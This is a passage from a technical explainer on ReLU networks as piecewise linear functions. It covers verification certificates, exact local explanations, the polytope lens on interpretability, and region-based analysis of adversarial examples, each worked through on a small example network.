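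For the example network, f ≤ 0 would require h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The certificate rules this out in the same three cases that branch and bound closed earlier:

| Case | What the network gives | Inequalities to add | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | h1 = 0 and h2 ≤ 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 1 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | h1 + h2 = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
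| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | h1 + h2 = 2x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that no multiplier is negative and that the sums are right. It also recomputes the triangle's upper line in the first row from the limits on z2. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found the multipliers, so the checker needs no optimiser, GPU code or commercial solver. It can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding. If the verifier's rounded multipliers leave a small remainder, the checker can bound it using the limits on the inputs.

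The main drawback of this kind of certificate is its size. It needs an entry for every case the search closed, and a hard problem can have millions of these cases. In a deep network, each entry may also have to justify the limits on many earlier neurons. The checker does not repeat the search, but it still has to go through every entry.

Adoption of certificates is limited. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are each tied to a particular verifier, so they can't check most others. The developers of Marabou and NeuralSAT have both published work on certificates, but VNN-COMP still doesn't require them. The organisers called requiring them a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026.

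A certificate would probably have exposed the average-pooling bug if the checker had read the layer's definition from the network file instead of trusting the verifier's bounds. It would not help with the network that adds and subtracts 2²⁴, because the proof is correct for exact arithmetic. Verifying that network requires a separate bound on the rounding error.

### Questions to ask about a "verified" network

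- **What is the exact statement?** It should give the set of inputs, the property and the network file, including any steps before or after the network that the proof leaves out.
- **Does it hold for the program that runs?** If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, ask how large the proved margin is and whether anyone has bounded the rounding error on the hardware in use.
- **Who could have noticed a mistake?** A certificate with an independent checker is the best answer. Otherwise, look for a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's libraries, and for tests with known answers that use the same types of layer.
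- **What happened to the unsolved cases?** A percentage of "verified" inputs should come with the number of timeouts.

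## Explaining one decision by its local linear formula

In a linear model such as logistic regression, the coefficients show how much each input contributes to the output. A ReLU network is also linear within each activation region, so its local affine map can explain a single decision in the same way, without any approximation. At (0.2, 0.6), the example network computes

f = 2.5 − x1 − x2.

The output of 1.7 is therefore the sum of a constant of 2.5, a contribution of −0.2 from x1 and a contribution of −0.6 from x2. Both inputs push the output towards class B, but the constant outweighs them. Raising either input by 0.1 would lower the output by 0.1.

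This explanation holds as long as x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. The nearest border is the diagonal x1 = x2, at a Euclidean distance of about 0.28, so the formula is exact everywhere within that distance. Every input that isn't on a border has a ball around it where its formula is exact. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) applies this kind of explanation to networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. Each random draw of the weights gives its own coefficients, so repeated draws show how uncertain the explanation is.

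### Layers as maximums of affine functions

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Networks (Extended Version)*, describe networks in terms of splines, which are functions made by joining simple pieces. A max-affine spline is the largest of several affine functions:

s(x) = max over r of (a_r·x + b_r).

A ReLU neuron is a max-affine spline with two pieces, 0 and w·x + b. Max-pooling has one piece for each value in its window, and leaky ReLU and the absolute value also fit the definition. A layer is a set of these splines side by side. The regions follow from which piece is largest, so nobody has to specify them separately, and they move when training changes the slopes a_r and offsets b_r.

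The maximum of several affine functions is always convex, but a whole network usually isn't. In the example network the output weights are negative, so f is the smallest of its four formulas:

f = min(2.5, 2.5 − x1 − x2, 2.5 − x1 + x2, 2.5 − 2x1).

Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a ReLU network is a single max-affine spline (a maximum of affine functions) if every layer after the first has only non-negative weights. A deep network with weights of both signs is generally neither a maximum nor a minimum of affine functions.

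### Templates

For a classifier, the local affine map gives the score of class c as

score_c(x) = A_c[x]·x + b_c[x],

where A_c[x] is the list of coefficients for that class and b_c[x] is the constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk call A_c[x] a template. The network multiplies each input value by the matching template value and adds up the products, much as a matched filter in signal processing looks for a known pattern in a noisy signal. Unlike an ordinary matched filter, the network uses a different template in each region.

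The template is the gradient of the class score, so one backward pass computes it. Researchers were already displaying such gradients as images called saliency maps. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that these maps are exact for piecewise linear networks, whereas for smooth ones they are only a first-order approximation.

A picture of the template leaves out the constant, which can decide the outcome. At (0.2, 0.6) the template is (−1, −1), and its product with the input is −0.8, which on its own would mean class B. Balestriero and Baraniuk measured the effect by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and classifying the test images with and without the constant:

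| Training | Accuracy with the constant | Accuracy from templates alone |
|---|---|---|
| No biases, no batch normalisation | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases, no batch normalisation | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Biases and batch normalisation | 80.6% | 34.6% |

Without the constant terms in its local linear formulas, the most accurate network is right only about a third of the time, so its saliency maps omit much of what determines its decisions.

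When the input is an 8, a template that resembles an 8 may also be partly a copy of that input, and not a description of what the network uses to recognise an 8. Balestriero and Baraniuk consider an idealised network whose templates can take any value for each training image, subject to a limit on their total size. They prove that the best template is a positive multiple of the image for the correct class and a negative multiple for every other class. On MNIST, a larger network came closer to this pattern than a smaller one.

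### Power diagrams

The spline view also gives a formula for which region an input belongs to. A Voronoi diagram divides space among a set of centres by assigning each point to the nearest one. A power diagram gives each centre μ an extra number ρ, called its radius, and assigns x to the centre with the smallest value of

‖x − μ‖² − ρ.

A larger radius enlarges a centre's region at the expense of its neighbours. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, prove that every layer divides its input space into a power diagram. For a single max-affine spline, the centre of piece r is its slope a_r and the radius is 2b_r + ‖a_r‖². Expanding the square gives

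‖x − a_r‖² − 2b_r − ‖a_r‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(a_r·x + b_r).

Since ‖x‖² is the same for every piece, the smallest value on the left belongs to the largest affine function. For a whole layer, the centre is the sum of the slopes that the neurons use, and the radius is twice the sum of their offsets plus ‖μ‖². In the example network all the offsets are zero:

| Activation pattern | Centre | Radius | Value at (0.2, 0.6) |
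|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | (2, 0) | 4 | −0.4 |
| Only z1 on | (1, 1) | 2 | −1.2 |
| Only z2 on | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Both off | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |

The smallest value is −1.2, which correctly gives the pattern "only z1 on". However, a centre isn't a typical member of its region, since (1, 1) lies on the border of its region and (0, 0) is a corner where all four regions meet. Each neuron contributes to the centre of every pattern in which it is on, so training can't adjust one region without changing others. In a deep network, each later layer has a power diagram in its own input space, which subdivides the regions of the layers before it.

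### OpenBox and its comparison with LIME

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces OpenBox, an explanation method built from these local formulas. OpenBox runs the network on every training example and, whenever a new activation pattern appears, stores the local affine map and the region's inequalities. It then explains a decision using the coefficients of the class scores, which explain the answer within the region, and the coefficients of the non-redundant inequalities, which explain why the input belongs to that region.

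Chu and colleagues tested their method on small greyscale pictures of clothing, with one network that separates ankle boots from bags and another that separates coats from pullovers. Each network had 784 inputs but only ten hidden neurons, which allow 1,024 possible on/off patterns. They found 78 of these patterns in the first network and 23 in the second.

Chu and colleagues mainly compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that randomly changes an input many times and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. A consistent method should give similar explanations for similar inputs, so they took 600 test images from each pair of classes and compared each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. OpenBox scored exactly 1 for about half the images, because each of these was in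 the same region as its neighbour. LIME scored much lower. Its local models' predictions also differed from the network's, by a wide margin for coats and pullovers, while OpenBox reproduced every prediction exactly.

Chu and colleagues also set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero. On average, this changed the network's predictions more with OpenBox's coefficients than with LIME's, which is evidence that OpenBox's coefficients identify pixels that affect the predictions.

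The consistency result depends heavily on the size of the networks. In a version of the coat and pullover network with sparse weights, one region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. That network is almost a linear classifier, so you would expect neighbouring images to share an explanation.

### What an exact formula can fail to explain

In a large network, neighbouring images may rarely share a region. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) note in *REALM* that activation patterns can be nearly unique to each input, which makes the explanations hard to compare. To merge regions, they train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original, cluster its activation patterns into a few groups and fit a sparse linear model to each group. A separate logistic regression explains why an input belongs to its group. These explanations are easier to compare, but they describe an approximation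 of the original network, so they lose the exactness of the local formula. For images, the linear models also use features from convolutional layers, so their coefficients don't refer to pixels.

Neighbouring formulas can also differ sharply. If x2 stays at 0.6 and x1 rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the example network's output falls only from 1.35 to 1.2, but the input crosses the diagonal and the coefficients jump from (−1, −1) to (−2, 0). So x2 goes from mattering as much as x1 to not mattering at all.

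However, Balestriero and colleagues point out in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* that the formulas are closely coupled because the output must be continuous. Two neighbouring formulas must agree along their shared border, so the coefficients can change only in the direction perpendicular to it. Here they change by (−1, 1), which is −1 times the weights of z2. Small jumps can still add up over many borders. Chu and colleagues cite 2017 work by Amirata Ghorbani and others, who produced images that looked the same and received the same prediction but had very different explanations. Exactness doesn't rule this out, since both explanations can be correct for their own regions.

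A formula with hundreds of coefficients may be unreadable even if it is stable. Chu and colleagues found the coefficients for coats and pullovers "cluttered". When they retrained the network with sparse, non-negative weights, the coefficients clearly highlighted the collar and chest of coats and the shoulders of pullovers. Test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%, but this method requires retraining the network. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) instead builds the linear model from a chosen subset of hidden units, called a path, and reports clearer and more consistent explanations than other methods. But different paths give different explanations of the same decision, so the result depends on the rule for choosing the path.

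The most serious limitation is that the local formula can be wrong about larger changes. Starting from (0.2, 0.6), it predicts that raising x1 will change the answer to class B at x1 = 1.9. The answer actually changes at 1.25, because the coefficient of x1 doubles beyond the diagonal. At (−1, 0), where both neurons are off, the formula is f = 2.5. Both coefficients are zero, which is correct for small changes but wrongly suggests that neither input matters. The region's inequalities define where the formula applies, but not what the network computes outside the region.

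### Answering "why" and "why not"

In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use the regions to answer two questions about a decision, mainly with controllers for autonomous systems in mind. They call the answers causal because each one states which conditions on the inputs led to the output.

To explain why the network chose a class, the method takes the region's inequalities, adds the condition that this class has the highest score, and removes whatever is redundant. For class A at (0.2, 0.6), this leaves

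x1 + x2 > 0, x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 < 2.5.

Woods and colleagues call such a list minimally complete, but it can contain conditions that don't affect the decision. For example, if x1 + x2 were zero or less while x1 ≤ x2, the output would be 2.5 and the answer would still be class A. The method drops only inequalities that aren't needed to describe this part of the region, so it can keep some that don't affect the class.

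To explain why the network did not choose another class, the method first checks whether that class can occur in the same region. Class B can occur in the region around (0.2, 0.6), so the explanation there is that x1 + x2 is below 2.5. Class B can't occur in the region around (−1, 0), so the method flips one neuron at a time, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where class B can occur. The explanation is "because x1 + x2 ≤ 0" if it flips z1 first, or "because x1 − x2 ≤ 0" if it flips z2 first. Neither is complete, because an input just across either border is still in class A.

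In the worst case, answering a "why not" question requires searching exponentially many patterns. Woods and colleagues report no experiments, and they concede that the explanations are arguably not very satisfying, because there are many conditions and each can involve every input. For networks with few inputs, they suggest listing the region's corners to get a range for each input. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since a box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners.

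PICE, a 2024 method by Villani and colleagues, lists all of a network's linear regions and finds provably minimal counterfactual explanations. Since a full list is rarely feasible, PICE also has a faster version that gives only a lower bound on the probability that its explanation is accurate.

### Proving that some inputs are enough

Verifiers can handle larger changes directly. A verified explanation is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, even if all the other inputs change by up to a given radius. The explanation is optimal if removing any input from the set would break the guarantee.

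In the example network, a radius of 1.1 around (0.2, 0.6) lets x2 range from −0.5 to 1.7. If x1 stays at 0.2, f never falls below 0.6 over that range. If x2 stays at 0.6 instead, x1 can rise to 1.3, where f is −0.1. At this radius, the value of x1 is therefore enough to explain the decision but the value of x2 isn't, even though their local coefficients are equal.

The basic algorithm goes through the inputs one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the decision stays the same when that input varies along with those already allowed to vary. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds the input to the explanation. An image with 784 pixels therefore needs up to 784 verification runs, each of which may be very slow.

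*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reduces this work with a program called FaVeX, which first tries to release large batches of pixels at once. It can also reuse the neuron splits from the previous run, and it starts its search for a counterexample from an input that was nearly one in that run.

When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the usual approach is to add that pixel to the explanation and hold it fixed from then on. FaVeX can instead mark the pixel as unknown and let it vary in later runs. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and the final explanation separates pixels that have a counterexample from those that are unresolved.

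The results for MNIST digits, using the usual approach for the two small networks and the new one for the others, were:

| ReLUs | Radius | Images tested | Pixels in the explanation (average) | Time per image (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 74 minutes |

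On the smallest network, releasing pixels one at a time without these shortcuts took 183 seconds. On the largest, the usual treatment of timeouts took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanation was included only because the verifier timed out. The new treatment found counterexamples for an average of 207 of the 457 pixels.

An explanation that covers 58% of the image is hard to read. De Palma and colleagues argue that the pixels with counterexamples are the informative ones, and show a digit where these pixels suggest a recognisable change in shape. But they tested the largest network on only three digits, and it had been specially trained to make verification easier.

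The explanation also depends on the order in which the program tries the pixels. With four different orders, the average explanation size for the largest network ranged from 429 to 552 pixels. The proof guarantees that the chosen pixels are enough for the decision, but a different set may be enough too.

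## Grouping regions to find what a network represents

In a large network, almost every input may have its own activation region, so a list of local formulas is too long to explain what the network has learned. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed looking at groups of neighbouring regions instead. They call an activation region a polytope and its activation pattern a spline code, after the spline theory of Balestriero and Baraniuk.

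Their proposal belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a trained network has learned. This requires a basic unit, a part of the network that researchers can interpret and study separately. The usual candidates were single neurons and directions.

### Neurons and directions with several meanings

One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic.

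A layer's outputs are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in the layer's activation space. A direction in this space is a fixed combination of neurons. Many researchers assume that each feature (anything the network represents, such as a cat's ear) has its own direction, and that the distance along it gives the feature's strength. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so one feature partly activates others.

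ReLU can remove the interference. In an example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose a later "car" neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5). A car wheel sets A and B to 1, so the car neuron outputs 0.5. A cat ear sets only A to 1, so the pre-activation is −0.5 and the output is zero.

Doubling the cat ear's activation sets A to 2, and the car neuron outputs 0.5, as it does for a wheel. The direction in the first layer is the same, but the later layer now represents a car. A direction may therefore keep its meaning only over a limited range of sizes, and the theory of features as directions doesn't specify that range.

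The problem isn't always severe. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network's answer changed to "cheetah", another big cat. They count such results as evidence for the view that directions represent features, and present their proposal as a way to modify it.

### Why neighbouring regions should act alike

The regions in this proposal can lie in the activation space of any layer. Two activations belong to the same region if they turn the same neurons on and off from that layer up to a chosen later one. Each on/off pattern therefore identifies both a region of activation space and a pathway through those layers.

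Crossing a boundary normally flips one neuron. In the formula A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1, this changes a single diagonal entry of D1 or D2, so A changes by a column of numbers times a row of numbers. The column gives the effect of the neuron's output on each final output, and the row gives the effect of each input on the neuron's pre-activation. This product has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero change. Flipping k neurons changes A by a matrix of rank at most k.

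If no neuron has unusually large weights, each flip changes only a small part of the map. Black and colleagues therefore use the Hamming distance between two patterns, which is the number of neurons that differ, as a rough measure of how differently the two regions behave. The measure is rough because it counts every neuron equally. In the example network, one flip can change the coefficients from (−1, −1) to (−2, 0), but that network has only two hidden neurons.

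A network can treat two inputs alike by placing them in nearby regions. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps. The map within a single region is affine, so there the view agrees with the theory that features are directions. Black and colleagues tested three predictions about what happens across regions.

### Do groups of regions have a single meaning?

The first prediction was that a polysemantic direction overlaps several groups of regions, each with one meaning. To find such groups, they collected activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small and grouped nearby ones with HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. They looked at the images or words in each group.

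Most of the groups appeared to have a single meaning. In InceptionV1, some contained particular kinds of animal. In GPT-2 small, there were groups for DNA sequences and, in later layers, for specific emotional states.

They repeated the experiment on the on/off patterns instead of the activations, using the Hamming distance. These patterns keep only the sign of each pre-activation, but the groups still made sense. An early layer had a group containing "http" and "https", and later layers had groups for synonyms of "patients" in medical trials, references to figures and tables, and decimal points in numbers. Each pattern implies thousands of inequalities, so it still contains much of the information about where the activation lies.

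The GPT-2 patterns don't describe exact linear regions because GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU. GELU turns a pre-activation of −0.5 into about −0.15, so a neuron that the pattern marks as off still affects the output. GELU's slope also changes continuously, so two inputs with the same pattern don't share one affine map. Attention, which mixes information from different words, also adds nonlinearity between the layers. Black and colleagues argue that their reasoning extends to GELU with blurred boundaries, but they tested only the signs of the pre-activations.

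The clustering is also weak evidence for the prediction. As one reader pointed out when the work appeared, we should expect similar examples to have similar activations. A stricter test would take one polysemantic direction, measure only how far each example lies along it, and check whether different distances correspond to different meanings.

Later work on single neurons comes closer to this. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reported that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept were polysemantic in the language models it examined. But different concepts tended to activate the same neuron in different ranges, with little overlap. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) addressed another weakness, the lack of a baseline for judging clusters. Its index compares the clusters among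 a neuron's strongest responses with what chance would produce. In the image classifier ResNet-50, Gupta and Kumar found neurons whose responses split into distinct, nameable groups, especially in later layers.

Black and colleagues also tested whether regions matter more than directions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes data as sums of a few non-negative parts, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. For each direction, they checked which pattern clusters contained the activations most closely aligned with it. If regions mattered more, even these directions might pass through clusters with different meanings.

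The directions were largely monosemantic, and the same was true in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions in a layer. They tested only the activation sizes that ordinary inputs produce, so the meaning could still change at larger ones.

### Are boundaries denser between classes?

The second prediction was that a network places more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. One reason to expect this is that ReLU has to keep overlapping features from activating each other. Another is that a classifier has to fold its data until flat boundaries can separate the classes, and each fold creates a region boundary.

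The mathematics does not guarantee this prediction, so it is a claim about what training does. In the example network, (0.2, 0.6) is in class A and (1.1, 1.5) is in class B, but z1 is the only neuron on for both. The points (0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, −0.6) are both in class A, but each neuron is on for one and off for the other.

To test it, Black and colleagues compared the activations of pairs of images in InceptionV1. They divided the Hamming distance between the two patterns by the Euclidean distance between the activations, because images of different classes usually have more distant activations. This density is 2/1.2, or about 1.7, for the two class A points above and zero for the pair from different classes.

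In the trained network, the average density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small compared with the average density, but unlikely to be due to chance (t = −14.7). In an untrained network, density was not lower within classes. The gap in the trained network grew towards the output, as expected if later layers represent features that matter for the class. For example, two pictures of dogs may share few lines and curves, but both contain fur and a dog's face.

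A second experiment gave weaker support. Black and colleagues followed curved paths between the activations of two images and estimated the density along the way from random nearby points. On paths between different classes, the density tended to be highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often, but they call this evidence tentative. Özkan and Hirsch later made exact counts on tumour data and found the same contrast between same-class and different-class cases, with a larger effect.

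### Do boundaries mark where a direction stops working?

The third prediction concerned how far an activation can be scaled before its direction changes meaning. If nearby regions have similar maps, scaling should change the network's answer mainly where the activation crosses many boundaries. To test this, Black and colleagues scaled activations in an early part of InceptionV1 up and down and plotted the density of boundaries alongside the class scores.

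As they scaled an activation down, the density of boundaries rose to a peak about halfway to the origin. The trained network seemed to have a shell of closely packed boundaries around the origin in every direction they examined. As they scaled activations up, the boundaries became sparser, but the predicted class still changed in many places. They concluded that the boundaries can at most show how far an activation can be scaled down before its direction stops being valid, not how far it can be scaled up.

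Even that may be too generous. The peak also appeared along random directions, so it doesn't identify the valid range of any particular feature. (It was absent in an untrained network, so training does produce it.)

The class changes at large scales are easier to explain. Scaling (0.2, 0.6) by a factor k in the example network gives f = 2.5 − 0.8k, so the answer changes from A to B at k = 3.125. No neuron switches at any positive k, because both boundaries pass through the origin. The answer changes because scaling multiplies the linear part of the formula but not the constant. Black and colleagues suggest a related reason, which is that a large activation can move a long way even when the map changes little. Neither effect would show up in a count of boundaries.

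### The objection that directions already work

A reader objected that the existence of activation regions doesn't show they are useful for interpretation, because every ReLU network has them, even one with random weights. The reader also argued that the theory of directions doesn't assume a linear network. A network can use its nonlinearities to turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the task of interpretation is to explain how. One example was the reader's own explanation of a network that does modular addition.

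The comparison of image pairs partly answers the first point. Only the trained network had fewer boundaries within classes, so training does affect how the boundaries are arranged. But a small average difference between classes doesn't help explain a particular computation.

For transformers specifically, the same reader objected that each layer rescales its input to a roughly standard length, so it would treat (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 1.2) almost identically. This rescaling would often destroy a feature's meaning if that meaning depended on size, so training should favour representing features as directions.

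The authors agreed that this was plausible and said they had not thought much about normalisation. They said meaningful directions and meaningful regions can coexist. If every boundary passes through the origin, as in the example network, scaling an activation never moves it into another region, so regions behave much like directions. They added that each layer is still nonlinear and that an explanation probably has to account for that somewhere.

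The paper says "we're not sure" whether regions are worth the extra complexity. Using them would gain little if networks represent most features as directions that are valid everywhere.

### Why clusters don't come apart

Another reader asked how regions could help separate a photograph of a duck on a sunny day into "duck" and "sunny day". With directions, the network could represent the photograph as the sum of a "duck" direction and a "sunny day" direction. A cluster of such photographs has a single meaning, and doesn't show what they share with other photographs of ducks or of sunny days.

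Sharkey accepted the problem and explained that a small region can mean one thing at one level of description and still combine several features at a lower level, which clustering can't separate. Black and colleagues make the same point in terms of sparsity, comparing clustering into N groups to having N features of which only one can be active at a time. Twenty features that can each be present or absent form about a million combinations. Each combination could need its own cluster, whereas a method that allows several features at once needs only the 20 features.

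Sharkey suggested looking for directions among the on/off patterns instead. A sunny day might correspond to a set of neurons that each tend to stay in the same state across sunny pictures. But he expected these sets to interact, because a neuron could belong to several of them, so adding them together wouldn't always work.

### From regions to weights

Sharkey later worked on sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. This allows an activation to contain several features at once, but by 2025 he no longer thought the directions sparse autoencoders find are basic units.

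In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), Sharkey said that the directions for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen tend to be similar. He argued that they shouldn't share an underlying "German" component if they were basic units of computation. He hypothesized that they are similar because the network later applies the same German-related computation to all of them. He therefore wanted to find the computations first, although he acknowledged that these might have a similar structure of their own.

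*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that splits a network's weights into components, instead of its activations. It searches for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

An activation pattern already identifies some of the weights that don't matter for an input. At (0.2, 0.6), deleting the weights of z2 from the example network leaves the output at 1.7, because that neuron is off. Deleting the weights of z1 instead raises the output to 2.5. But weights can also be irrelevant to an input when every neuron is on, if they respond only to directions perpendicular to the current activation. A component can also be spread across many neurons, which the activation pattern would not reveal.

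In the first version, each component needed as much memory as the whole model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) used smaller components, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. It also made the test stricter. Removing any combination of the components judged unnecessary for an input, wholly or partly, should not change the output much. The method searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and trains the components to make that change small.

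*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The components were about as easy to interpret as those from methods that work on activations, and some described computations spread over several attention heads. The paper also uses the components to edit the model's emoticon predictions by hand. Its announcement calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but so far the evidence comes from a very small model.

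### Other kinds of region

The idea that meaning is local outlasted the original method. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) credits the idea to the polytope lens. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups activation patterns by Hamming distance to help detect unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't require the groups to have a meaning people can name.

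Other researchers study curved shapes in activation space. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small model that predicts pictures of a car in a valley. As the car's position changes, the model's activations follow a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly. Moving it in a straight line between points on the curve produced garbled pictures, or made the car jump where the line met another part of the curve. Moving activations in a single direction can therefore fail between two points where the network works well.

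*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface with few dimensions. By the review's standard, strengthening or suppressing a feature should also change the related behaviour. The clustering experiments with GPT-2 and InceptionV1 don't meet this standard, because they grouped activations without changing them.

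Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) made such changes in *From Directions to Regions*. They divided the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions. Each region has its own centre and ten directions, so an activation is roughly a centre plus a small movement along those directions. The method, a mixture of factor analysers, places regions where activations are common. It doesn't use the points at which neurons switch, so it also works with smooth activation functions.

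One broad region covered film genres, and its directions separated fantasy from television series and detective stories. Larger themes such as emotions spanned several neighbouring regions. When Shafran and colleagues checked 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% with all three.

They then tested whether changing the parts they had found would change the model's answers in the intended way. In three tests, the part represented a fact about an entity, such as its continent. In the fourth, it represented the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The scores for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent, were:

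| What the part represents | Sparse autoencoder | Centres and directions | Centres only | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72 | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| Language | 59 | 64 | 64 | 70 |
| Country | 56 | 60 | 59 | 68 |
| Position of the answer | 65 | 80 | 39 | 92 |

Knowing the region was almost enough for facts about entities, but the score for the position of the answer halved without the directions inside each region. In this model at least, some information depends on the region and some on the location within it, so both are needed.

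In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) again use regions with flat sides, here those of a sparse autoencoder with ReLU. They choose a few neurons and take the inputs for which all of them are on. The region for a full activation pattern can be too small to match a human concept, because the pattern fixes the state of every neuron, and the region where a single neuron is on can be too large, because it is a whole half-space.

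Such a set is always convex, which limits the concepts it can capture. Class A in the example network is the set where x1 < 1.25, x1 + x2 < 2.5 and x1 − x2 < 2.5, so three suitable neurons would describe it exactly. Class B contains (0, 3) and (0, −3) but not the point halfway between them, (0, 0). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (0, 0), so no choice of neurons can describe class B as one such group.

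## Finding the nearest adversarial example region by region

An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute the local affine map at any input and use its coefficients to find which small changes lower the correct class's score fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this near-linear behaviour is the main reason adversarial examples exist. Later researchers used the exact linear regions to test that explanation and to find adversarial examples closer to the original input, some of them provably the closest possible.

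### The linear explanation

Take a linear score w·x + b with n inputs, and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every input by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size m, the score changes by

ε·m·n.

No single input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n, the number of inputs. With m and ε both equal to 0.01, changing 100 pixels moves the score by 0.01, and changing 100,000 pixels moves it by 10. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

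The fast gradient sign method attacks a network by treating it as linear. It computes one gradient and changes each input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Maxout networks are piecewise linear because each unit outputs the largest of several affine functions. A plain linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images under the same attack, so the weakness doesn't depend on depth.

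The explanation also accounts for adversarial examples that fool several networks, since networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the linear classifier also got an adversarial example made for the maxout network wrong, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

In the example network, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the gradient at (0.2, 0.6) is (−1, −1). The fast gradient sign method therefore raises both inputs equally, and f reaches zero when each has risen by 0.85. This is the smallest change that brings f to zero, if we measure a change by its largest coordinate.

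### Counting the pieces along an attack

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the explanation with ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every linear piece along a line segment. Each first-layer pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the segment. If its values at the two ends, p and q, have opposite signs, it crosses zero at a fraction p/(p − q) of the way from the first end to the second. These crossings divide the segment into pieces, and the algorithm repeats the process on each piece at the next layer.

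For example, z2 rises from −0.4 to 0.65 along the segment from (0.2, 0.6) to (1.25, 0.6). It crosses zero 38% of the way along, at (0.6, 0.6), which splits the segment into two linear pieces. Because a line has one dimension, the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with over 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces on the lines between test images and the adversarial examples that the fast gradient sign method produced from them. The lines crossed many pieces, so an image and its adversarial example were generally not in the same linear region. The lines also usually crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions. For one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio of adversarial to random counts was 1.36, although for a quarter of the lines it was below 0.99. Along the adversarial lines, the gradient differed from the gradient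 at the original image by more than 250% on average.

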